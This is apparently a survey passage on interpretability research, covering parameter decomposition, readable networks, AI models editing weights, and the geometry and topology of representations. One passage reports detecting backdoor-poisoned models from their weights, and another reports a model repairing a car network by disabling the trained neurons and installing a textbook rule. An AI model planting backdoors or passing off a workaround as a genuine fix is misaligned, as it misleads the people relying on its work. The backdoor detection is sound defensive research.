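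Suppose the network's inputs always lie along either (1, 1) or (1, −1). With the first split, every input needs both pieces. With the second split, inputs along (1, 1) need only its first piece, and inputs along (1, −1) need only its second. The second split therefore better describes how the network uses this matrix, although we could not tell this from the matrix alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces so that as few as possible matter on each token. A second neural network estimates each piece's importance, from 0 to 1. Any combination of pieces with an importance of 0 should be removable, each wholly or partly, without changing the output.

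The last requirement rules out pieces that seem unimportant only because they cancel each other out. Suppose on some input one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 5. An earlier version of the method removed a random amount of each piece. In this example, doing so would change the logit by about 1.7 on average, and with hundreds of pieces a random choice would rarely come close to the worst combination. The new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the combination that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it.

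The researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It gave a better trade-off than transcoders between the number of active pieces and the accuracy of the output. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features, with less feature splitting. They also covered attention layers, including computations spread over several heads. As a demonstration, the researchers used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emoticons.

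*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* builds attribution graphs from these pieces, and the adversarial test turned out to be important for finding the ones that mattered. The paper's announcement says this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of subnetworks found without the test. The doubt seems reasonable, because a circuit that passes only when everything outside it is removed at once could depend on the kind of cancellation described above. It is not clear that the method will work as well on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is about 120 times larger than the one in the paper.

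### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network to have small circuits from the start. In November 2025, OpenAI presented a transformer trained this way. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* reports that only about one in a thousand of its weights is nonzero and that its circuits are roughly 16 times smaller than those in comparable dense models. At that sparsity, a neuron that could read from 2,000 numbers in the residual stream would have about two connections left, few enough for a person to follow.

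Sparse weights make the model much less capable. Leo Gao of OpenAI estimated that it was at most as capable as GPT-1, the company's 2018 language model, though t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box* notes that nobody had compared the two directly.

Korznikov and colleagues restricted the number of active neurons instead. Their five-layer model learned from short children's stories, and its neurons were much easier to describe than those of ordinary models. These are the average detection scores for 100 neurons from each model, where guessing gives 0.5:

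| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons per layer, eight active | 0.866 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 0.605 |

The circuit for "eat" is easy to read. Early neurons respond to phrases such as "looking for something" and to a character's hunger, and later ones promote verbs and then "eat" itself. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely, and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely. Of 15 other prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and the median size was 12.

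The researchers estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires making the layer 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. The dense model, with no limit on active neurons, reached the same loss with only an eighth as many neurons. Children's stories use a small vocabulary and simple plots, so the increase in size could be quite different for a general-purpose model.

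Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, tried to make the individual numbers in MLP outputs readable. In their design, each of 768 small experts writes to only one of these numbers, and a router chooses 38 experts for each token. They had a language model describe each number and tested how specifically the description fitted it. Their design scored 0.523, compared with 0.375 for a dense model, 0.268 for a standard mixture of experts, and 0.489 for a sparse autoencoder trained on the dense model.

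The readable model had a slightly lower loss than the dense one, at 2.417 compared with 2.452, though it stored more than twice as many parameters. The standard mixture of experts, which used about 3% more computation, reached 2.22. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of 10.9% for the correct next token, compared with 8.9% for the readable model, so choosing the readable model would mean giving up a lot of performance. The guarantee also covers only one layer's output, since attention and later layers can mix the numbers again.

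### AI models that read and repair weights

If AI models could understand weights directly, people might not need to make networks more readable. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read, repaired and wrote neural networks. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, collects their results, including two failures:

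| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that stalls a simulated car at a ramp | Success in all 1,024 trials |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | From 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 270M at maths | From 6.8% to between 7.0% and 7.7% |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two Gemma models | 0 of 4 attempts |

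For the car, Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, without running the network. For the maths task, it could run the language model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Astra picked out the sycophantic Gemma model, the one that flatters users, only when it could also see attention patterns on prompts it had written. With those patterns, it succeeded for all three pairs of models.

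Before the edit, about 93% of Qwen's answers ran to the token limit, mostly because the model kept repeating itself. When Kundu retested the unedited model, every answer that finished was correct. Astra traced the looping to one direction that two MLP layers wrote to the residual stream, and subtracted that direction by changing 131,072 weights. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33%, so the improvement on Qwen does not mean that Astra taught it maths. Gemma rarely loops, so Astra had no similar problem to fix there.

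A successful repair is also weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Kundu gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% without removing any internal direction. Claude reduced all the logits by about a third, made the word "Wait" less likely, and made the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. Reducing the logits makes the choice of token more random. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying them by 0.6 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.54. Reducing the logits alone raised the maths score to about 21%, so it accounts for less than a third of the gain.

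*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes another repair, in which gradient descent found edits in the first three layers that stopped the loops. The smallest edit changed only 140 weights. The edits mostly add the same vector for every input. At least three different changes can therefore stop the same behaviour, and at most one of them needs to act where the behaviour starts.

A repair can even succeed without using what the network has learned. Claude fixed a network that failed to drive a car up a hill, raising its success rate from 0% to 100%. But in four of five attempts, Claude switched off the trained neurons and installed a simple textbook rule that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. The MIT repair was closer to a real edit, because it added a path that gets the car over the ramp and then returns control to the trained network.

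Reading weights has similar limits. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Astra could name the four games, and that shuffling the weights reduced its accuracy to chance. But each input to these networks represents one kind of object at one position on a grid, so the first layer's weights form a rough picture of the board. A person can see the paddle in Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man in a simple heatmap of these weights.

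To test whether Astra could find more than this, the team at the Alan Turing Institute trained networks on three other games, two of which it had invented. Astra reliably worked out the layouts but mostly missed the rules. In one game, the player is an asteroid that tries to hit a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra correctly described a player moving down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it called the game Frogger all three times and never identified the ship as the source of the bullets.

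Even small networks become harder to read as they grow. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites Liu and Yang's finding that Astra, without tools, reads networks of 353 weights reliably but does worse at 3,457. The games are easier than one would expect from these numbers because their inputs form a picture.

Networks that AI models write are much easier to read. When Astra wrote a network to play Breakout, only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude to translate it into ordinary code without running it, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. The network was readable because Astra had started from a plan that could be written as a short program. No such program exists for recognising handwritten digits, and Astra's networks for that task averaged 50% accuracy, compared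 with 97% for a trained network of the same size. This kind of readability may therefore be hardest to get for the tasks that most need neural networks.

Safety researchers would most like to use weight reading to find hidden behaviour without triggering it. Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them to write gibberish after a particular keyword. They gave Astra the weights of a clean model and a poisoned one as text, with no way to run code. Astra picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training. When the researchers added the poison only at the end of training, Astra succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. In a harder test with pairs of small add-ons to a language model, Astra picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases.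 It never identified the keyword or described what any of the malicious models did.

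## The geometry of representations

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors all work with directions in activation space. But some concepts have several values, such as the days of the week, and researchers can record an activation for each value and study the shape these activations form. If the seven days form a ring, for example, the network represents Sunday as a neighbour of Monday, which a list of seven separate features would not show.

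### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models encode concepts as directions. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) calls this idea informal. The hypothesis has several versions, and the usual one adds that an activation is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. Sparse autoencoders rely on this version.

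A single direction can encode how French a text is, but it is a poor way to encode which day it is. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, use a broader hypothesis:

$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f \in F(x)} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $F(x)$ is the set of features present, and $\rho_f(x)$ is the strength of feature $f$. The vector $v_f(x)$ has length 1 and lies in the feature's own low-dimensional subspace. The usual version keeps $v_f$ constant, but this one lets it vary within that subspace, so "day of the week" can be one feature with seven vectors. If the vectors for all of a feature's values lie on a smooth shape, that shape is a manifold.

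The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, which is one for a curve and two for a surface. The space needed to contain the manifold can have more dimensions. A circle and a corkscrew both have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but the circle needs two dimensions and the corkscrew needs three. Curvature measures how sharply a shape bends. It is 0 for a straight line and $1/r$ for a circle of radius $r$. For surfaces, *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025) associates positive curvature with sphere-like shapes and negative curvature with saddles. Rotating the activation space changes none of these quantities, which is useful because the residual stream has no preferred axes.

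### Days, months, years and numbers

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that several language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It tested whether models use these circles with 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. GPT-2 has both circles but answers almost none of the prompts correctly, so a network can have a circular representation without being able to calculate with it.

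Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions and found that the circles also bend up and down, which a flat plot doesn't show. In an OpenAI embedding model, colour names form a similar loop, in the order of the colour wheel.

GPT-2 represents the years 1900 to 1999 along an open curve, in almost perfect order but with uneven spacing. Distances along the curve have a correlation of 0.99 with differences in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 0.41 and the gap between 1900 and 1910 is 0.09, so the later decade takes up more than four times as much of the curve as the earlier one. The researchers chose this scale after even spacing had failed to fit, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

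They measured distance along the curve because of a theorem that needs only one assumption about nearby values. Suppose the cosine similarity of two values is $g(d^2)$, where $d$ is the small distance between them as concepts. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between the activations is then

$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

Each small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the matching step between concepts, and the same ratio holds for the length of the whole path. It need not hold for the straight-line distance between two points on the curve.

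Numbers have a more elaborate shape. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent them on generalised helices. A simple helix places the number $n$ at

$$\left(n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

If $T$ is 10, the first coordinate gives the size of the number and the angle gives its last digit. The models add numbers by combining their angles, a method the paper calls the Clock algorithm. To add 7 and 8, for example, they combine 252° and 288° to get 540°, which is the same angle as 180° and represents 5, the last digit of 15. Similarly, Claude adds 36 and 59 using one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. The paper conjectures that the circles make addition more accurate, since the straight part of the representation is noisy.

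### Seven days on a circle

A small example shows what a circle makes easy and what it makes difficult. Place the days at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Each day is about 51.4° from the next, so adding three days is a rotation by 154.3°:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.90 & -0.43 \\ 0.43 & -0.90 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by this matrix maps Monday to Thursday and Friday to Monday. If the days were numbered along a line from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, adding three to Friday would give 7, which is past the end of the week.

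If a researcher steers from Monday to Thursday in a straight line, the midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), which has a length of only 0.22, and no day lies there.

| Day | Position | Dot product with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 0.05 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.20 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0.20 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.05 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.14 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 |
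| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.14 |

If the logit for each day is five times the dot product, Tuesday and Wednesday each get a probability of 29% at the midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday, and 48% at the midpoint of the arc. The straight path passes through a region where the evidence for every day is weak. A real model chooses from many thousands of tokens, so in that region an unrelated token could become more likely than any of the seven days.

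### Finding a shape

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) looked for such curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded an activation from layer 28 for each one. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point per day and removed most of the differences due to wording. They then used principal component analysis to keep the 64 directions in which the activations varied most, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Finally, they replaced the activation with points along the curve and recorded the model's output.

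The last step is essential because the researchers supply the order of the days, and a flexible curve can pass through any seven points. The averages cannot show whether a position between Monday and Tuesday represents anything in the model. Topological methods can test for a loop without fitting a curve, but they also cannot show whether the model uses the loop.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Researchers who suspect a circle may see one in a plot where a line or a set of clusters would fit as well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare the alternatives. Supervised multidimensional scaling starts with a formula for how far apart two values would be if the proposed shape were correct. For dates on a circle, with the year running from 0 to 1 and $\delta$ as the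 gap between two dates, the distance is

$$d = 2\sin\left(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)\right)$$

This puts 31 December next to 1 January, whereas on a line they would be at opposite ends. The method then looks for a linear projection $W$, usually into three dimensions, that reproduces these distances:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \le j}\left(\lVert W(x_i - x_j)\rVert^2 - d(y_i, y_j)^2\right)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an activation and $y_i$ is its value. The researchers test the projection on activations left out of the fitting. Their measure of error, called stress, is the sum of squared differences between actual and ideal distances, divided by the sum of squared ideal distances. Repeating this for several shapes and choosing the one with the lowest stress makes the question one of model selection.

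Dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. The shape also depended on the question. The same dates formed a circle when the model had to say who did something first, but clusters when it had to say who was born in spring. The results were mostly consistent across three model families, and across Llama models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. The logarithmic spacing may be an artifact, though, because the researchers spaced the durations in their prompts logarithmically.

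The best-scoring shape often leads by only a small margin. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.29 and the next best shape 2.12 (higher is better). Tiblias and colleagues had to repeat their tests many times to separate the candidates, and their method can only rank shapes that someone has proposed. However, the method does not find structure in all data. Durations in the same model scored 2.17 on a straight line with the correct labels and 0.47 with shuffled labels.

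The team also added noise in the first layer to the subspaces it had found. Noise in only two dimensions reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. So the model uses information in these subspaces. But the noise destroys both the information and its circular arrangement, so this experiment cannot show that the model needs the circle.

### Steering along a curve

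Researchers can test the shape itself by comparing movement along the curve with movement across it. Wurgaft and colleagues, most of them at Goodfire, started with a setting where the result is easy to see. They used mountain car, a standard simulation in which a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb a hill, and trained a network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. Part of the network turns each frame into 64 numbers, and these activations form a curve as the car's position changes.

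When the researchers moved the activation along this curve, the car in the predicted image drove smoothly up the hill. Moving it in a straight line between the same two positions made the car blur and then jump to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* explains that some straight paths pass through a distant part of the curve, which makes the car briefly appear somewhere else.

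The wall at the left and the goal at the right give similar activations, so the curve almost closes on itself. The straight-line distance between two activations is therefore almost useless as a guide to distance between positions. It had a correlation of 0.06 with distance along the output curve, while distance along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99. The second figure is less impressive than it seems, and the images are better evidence, because the researchers calculated the "output" distribution over positions from distances between activations.

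The tests on Llama 3.1 8B did use the model's real outputs. For each pair of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, the researchers steered along the curve and along a straight line, with 50 points on each path. They then measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without steering. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$, the distance is

$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

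which is zero if they are identical. These are the totals over each path, averaged across all pairs:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-consecutive days, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any day.

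They also ran the test in reverse. They specified a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring the activations to lie on the curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were only 0.47 and 0.24.

These tasks favour the method because the concept is also the answer and layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so we would expect activations and outputs to have related shapes. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested refusal, sycophancy or outputs longer than one token. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested curved paths for traits such as power-seeking in small models. It reports larger gains for these behavioural traits than for linguistic ones such as humour, and the largest gains where curvature was high.

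Steering along curved paths can also avoid side effects. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model estimated the distribution behind a series of numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Steering the estimated mean to 500 along a straight line made the predictions much more spread out, while following the curve kept their standard deviation close to 100.

### Points off the curve

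An activation inside the circle may still be meaningful. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday could represent uncertainty between the two days, in which case linear steering would produce that uncertainty.

In *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, Yocum, Allen and colleagues study features whose value is a whole function, such as a belief that assigns a probability to every day. Their linear field probe replaces the single vector of an ordinary linear probe with a vector $\phi(z)$ for every input $z$ to the function, and it reads the function's value at $z$ from an activation $h$ as $h \cdot \phi(z)$. They prove that the shape traced by these vectors determines exactly which functions the network can represent linearly.

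On the weekday circle, $h \cdot \phi(z)$ always rises and falls once per circuit. A flat circle therefore cannot represent "Monday or Thursday, but not Tuesday". In the table above, the midpoint scores highest for Tuesday and Wednesday, which it should rule out. Adding two dimensions for a wave that rises and falls twice per circuit would allow both Monday and Thursday to score highest. This may partly explain why a model would bend a circle into extra dimensions.

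*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this kind of uncertainty in the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Its main test uses 6,720 prompts, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which cover every pair of days and five balances between the two. If weekdays form a continuous ring, the representation of a sentence that leans towards Monday should fall on the arc between the two days. If each day is a separate spoke from the centre, the representation should be a mix of the two spokes, leaving the arc empty. The paper's title implies that the days are spokes, which would mean that researchers added the smooth curve between them.

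### Counting characters in a line

The curve with the best evidence represents a quantity that has many values. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model has to compute how many characters the current line has, how long lines usually are, and whether the next word fits, because its input doesn't state any of these. When the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku reliably predicted the breaks by the third line.

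The average residual stream activations for each character count from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that resembles a helix. Six dimensions account for 95% of its variance. A linear probe can still recover the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, just as height alone identifies the floor on a spiral staircase, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a line.

Ten learned features cover the curve, each active over part of it. One responds when the character count is about 35 to 55 and another when it is about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that respond to particular locations.

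To test whether Haiku uses the curve, researchers took a prompt where the current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Ablating the subspace greatly increased loss only when the next token was a line break.

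The model then has to compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at each line break. Some attention heads do this with weights that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the attention score (the dot product of query and key) is highest when the count is slightly below the width.

A simplified version with 2° of circle per character shows the advantage over a line. With an offset of five characters, the score for count $i$ and width $k$ is

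$$\cos\left(2^\circ \times (i + 5 - k)\right)$$

The score is 1 at 45 characters in a 50-character line and 0 at 100 characters in a 150-character line, where there is still plenty of room. If the character count and the line length were both represented on a straight line, their dot product would be their product, 2,250 in the first case and 15,000 in the second. It would grow with the length of the line of text, however much room was left.

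One such head cannot separate all the values, because its score falls on both sides of the peak. In this example, it gives the same score with 0 or 10 characters left. In Haiku, one head produces similar outputs with 5 or 17 characters left. The model combines the outputs of several heads with different offsets to separate all the values. After studying the first head, the researchers had predicted that they would find more.

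Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Its late layers represent these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the two representations are added, a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. A boundary calculated from averages predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Attention heads also build the curve. The outputs of five heads in the first layer each lie almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when they are added together. Each head estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, assuming about four characters per token, and then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

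The researchers used this account to find a way to disrupt the model's predictions. In records of changes to code, the symbols "@@" mark positions, and some of the counting heads also attend to them. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, which disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly those common in code, caused serious disruption. Pairs that drew more of the counting heads' attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more.

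The study began with learned features, after an earlier attempt with probes and patching had made little progress because the researchers were looking for the wrong quantities. They say their result demonstrates that such curves exist, but they still lack a general method for finding them. Goodfire has since described an automated search that found a curve nobody had specified, which arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore".

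### Why such shapes might arise

One theory derives the shapes from statistics of the training text. Suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on the number of months between them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The basic patterns, or eigenvectors, of any such table are waves around the year. A model with limited room keeps the strongest waves. If the strongest is the one that rises and falls once a year, month $j$ gets the coordinates

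$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12}\right)$$

and the twelve months form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove this for simple word-embedding models and find that the predictions also match large language models.

The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They explain this with a hidden variable, such as the time of year, that also affects many other words. For example, January and February would both still appear near "snow". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and derives the circle of fifths for the embeddings of musical chords.

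Training statistics may not explain every shape. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama the sequence of words from a long random walk through it. The model's activations came to reflect the grid, although nothing in its training had placed those words side by side. The researchers could also steer the model up and down the grid without moving it left or right.

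A second theory is that curved representations let later layers calculate more functions. Modell and colleagues point out that a linear readout of a straight line can only rise or fall steadily. If a network stores a number $z$ between 0 and 1 as the curve $(z, z^2)$, a linear readout can also compute $z - z^2$, which is highest at 0.5, so it could detect middling values. Curves in more dimensions allow more complicated functions.

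Gurnee and colleagues emphasise that space is limited. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting them all on a line would either place neighbours too close together to distinguish or require enormous activations for the high counts. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without enormous activations. It also creates ripples in similarity, so a count's vector is similar to those of its neighbours, opposed to those further away, and slightly similar to those further still.

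These theories are compatible. The text may determine which values are neighbours, while the required computations and limited space determine how the curve bends.

### Structure that random data also has

Some reported shapes turned out not to need this kind of explanation. Park and colleagues had found two patterns in Gemma's token vectors. The vector for a broad concept such as "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and the categories of a concept formed the corners of a polytope, a generalization of the triangle to many dimensions.

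In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same patterns for categories made of unrelated words, and even for untrained random vectors. They attribute the patterns to the high dimension of the space and to a preprocessing step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. This makes the vectors as close to perpendicular as possible.

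Once the vectors are perpendicular, the first pattern follows from arithmetic. If "dog" is at (1, 0), "trout" is at (0, 1), and "animal" is their average, (0.5, 0.5), then the difference between "dog" and "animal" is (0.5, −0.5), whose dot product with "animal" is zero. The result would be the same with "Tuesday" in place of "trout". The second pattern is just as easy to obtain, because almost any four points in a 2,048-dimensional space are the corners of a tetrahedron.

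In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the criticism, one of the original researchers accepted that the experiments had too few baselines and reported new ones. Shuffled token vectors gave perpendicular concepts when the broad category contained the words of the narrow one, as in the example above. When the team estimated the two concepts from separate words, the pattern disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. So the perpendicularity does seem to partly reflect meaning. The polytopes are still weak evidence, since nonsense categories form them too.

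The criticism applies less directly to circles, because the points on a circle have an order. Seven points placed at random around a ring have a 1 in 360 chance of being in weekday order, in either direction. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million. These odds assume that the researcher looked at only one projection. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some linear projection will put seven averages in almost any arrangement, including a perfect ring. A projection fitted to the labels therefore needs held-out data and a comparison with shuffled labels, as in the work of Tiblias and colleagues.

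Ripples are weak evidence for a similar reason. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its nearest neighbours in a fixed order and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve much like Haiku's, even though no language model was involved. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes the evidence for many broad claims about neural geometry as suggestive but partial. The evidence for the character curve is stronger because the researchers also found the heads that rotate it, and could change where the model broke a line by moving the activation to another count.

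## The topology of representations

Topology studies the properties of a shape that stay the same when it is stretched or bent without tearing it or gluing parts of it together. For example, if a model's representations of the weekdays form a ring, they still form a loop when the ring is squashed into an oval or bent through extra dimensions. Researchers can use topology to look for loops in a set of activations without fitting a curve.

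### Pieces, loops and cavities

A shape's Betti numbers count its separate pieces ($\beta_0$), its independent loops ($\beta_1$) and its enclosed cavities ($\beta_2$):

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two loops of a torus run around its central hole and around its tube.

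Betti numbers don't measure lengths, angles or curvature. The twisting curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters has one piece and no loops, so it has the same Betti numbers as a straight line or a single point. Betti numbers also don't depend on labels, so they are the same for a ring with the days in scrambled order as for one in calendar order.

### Persistent homology

A set of activations is a cloud of separate points, so strictly speaking it has as many pieces as points and no loops. To find a larger shape, researchers have to decide which points are close enough to join. Persistent homology tries every distance instead of choosing one. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, a survey, describe the usual version, called the Vietoris–Rips filtration:

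1. Start with a distance threshold of zero and gradually raise it.
2. Join two points once the distance between them is no greater than the threshold.
3. Fill in a triangle once all three of its sides are present, a tetrahedron once all six of its edges are, and so on in higher dimensions.
4. Record the threshold at which each piece, loop or cavity appears (its birth) and the one at which it disappears (its death).

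A piece dies when it merges with another, and a loop dies when filled triangles close it. At any threshold, the number of loops is

$$\beta_1 = (E - V + \beta_0) - T$$

where $V$ is the number of points and $E$ the number of edges. The part in brackets counts the independent closed paths along the edges, and $T$ is the number of those paths that the triangles close.

Take the seven weekdays, equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. Days one, two and three steps apart are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 apart in a straight line, so the shape changes only at those thresholds:

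| Threshold | Edges | Triangles | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.87 to 1.56 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.56 to 1.95 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.95 and above | 21 | 35 | 1 | 0 |

At a distance of 0.87, each day joins its neighbours, and the seven pieces become one ring. At 1.56, triangles such as Monday–Wednesday–Tuesday appear and thicken the ring into a band. The 14 edges connecting the seven days form 14 − 7 + 1 = 8 independent closed paths, and the triangles fill seven of them, leaving the hole in the centre. At 1.95, the first triangles that surround the centre appear, such as Monday–Wednesday–Friday, and fill the hole.

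A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with its birth on the horizontal axis and its death on the vertical. This loop is at (0.87, 1.95), so it lasts for 1.08. Researchers usually treat long-lasting features as real and those near the diagonal, where birth equals death, as noise. Small errors in the activations change the diagram only slightly. If no activation moves by more than 0.05, no distance between activations changes by more than 0.1, so the loop's birth and death can't shift by more than 0.1.

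### What can hide a loop

Missing or stray points can do much more damage:

| Points | Loop appears | Loop disappears |
|---|---|---|
| All seven days | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| Sunday missing | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| Saturday and Sunday missing | Never | |
| All seven days and a point at the centre | 0.87 | 1.00 |

Without Sunday, the ring closes only when Saturday joins Monday at distance 1.56. Without the whole weekend, Friday joins Monday only at 1.95, when triangles fill everything in, so no loop appears. A point at the centre is at distance 1 from every day, so it fills the hole soon after the ring forms. A prompt that leaves the day ambiguous might produce such an activation.

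Noise spread over many dimensions also hides loops. Suppose each activation has 4,096 numbers, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05. The noise adds about 2 × 4,096 × 0.05² = 20.5 to every squared distance. Neighbouring days are then about 4.61 apart and the most distant ones about 4.93, so the loop persists over a distance range of only 0.32. Averaging 100 prompts for each day would raise this back to about 1.02.

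The choice of distance also matters. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) prefer cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), partly because straight-line distances become nearly equal in high dimensions. But in the noisy example, cosine distances are also nearly equal, ranging only from about 0.94 to 1.08. Cosine distance also ignores the lengths of vectors, so two rings around the origin, one five times the size of the other, would look like a single ring.

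The computation needed for persistent homology grows quickly with the number of points. Seven points can form 35 triangles, 500 points about 21 million, and 3,481 points about 7 billion. Ballester and colleagues consider the amount of computation probably the most critical drawback of topological methods for neural networks. To reduce it, researchers often use small samples, join each point only to its nearest neighbours, or count only connected pieces, which requires no triangles.

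### Drawing the cloud as a graph

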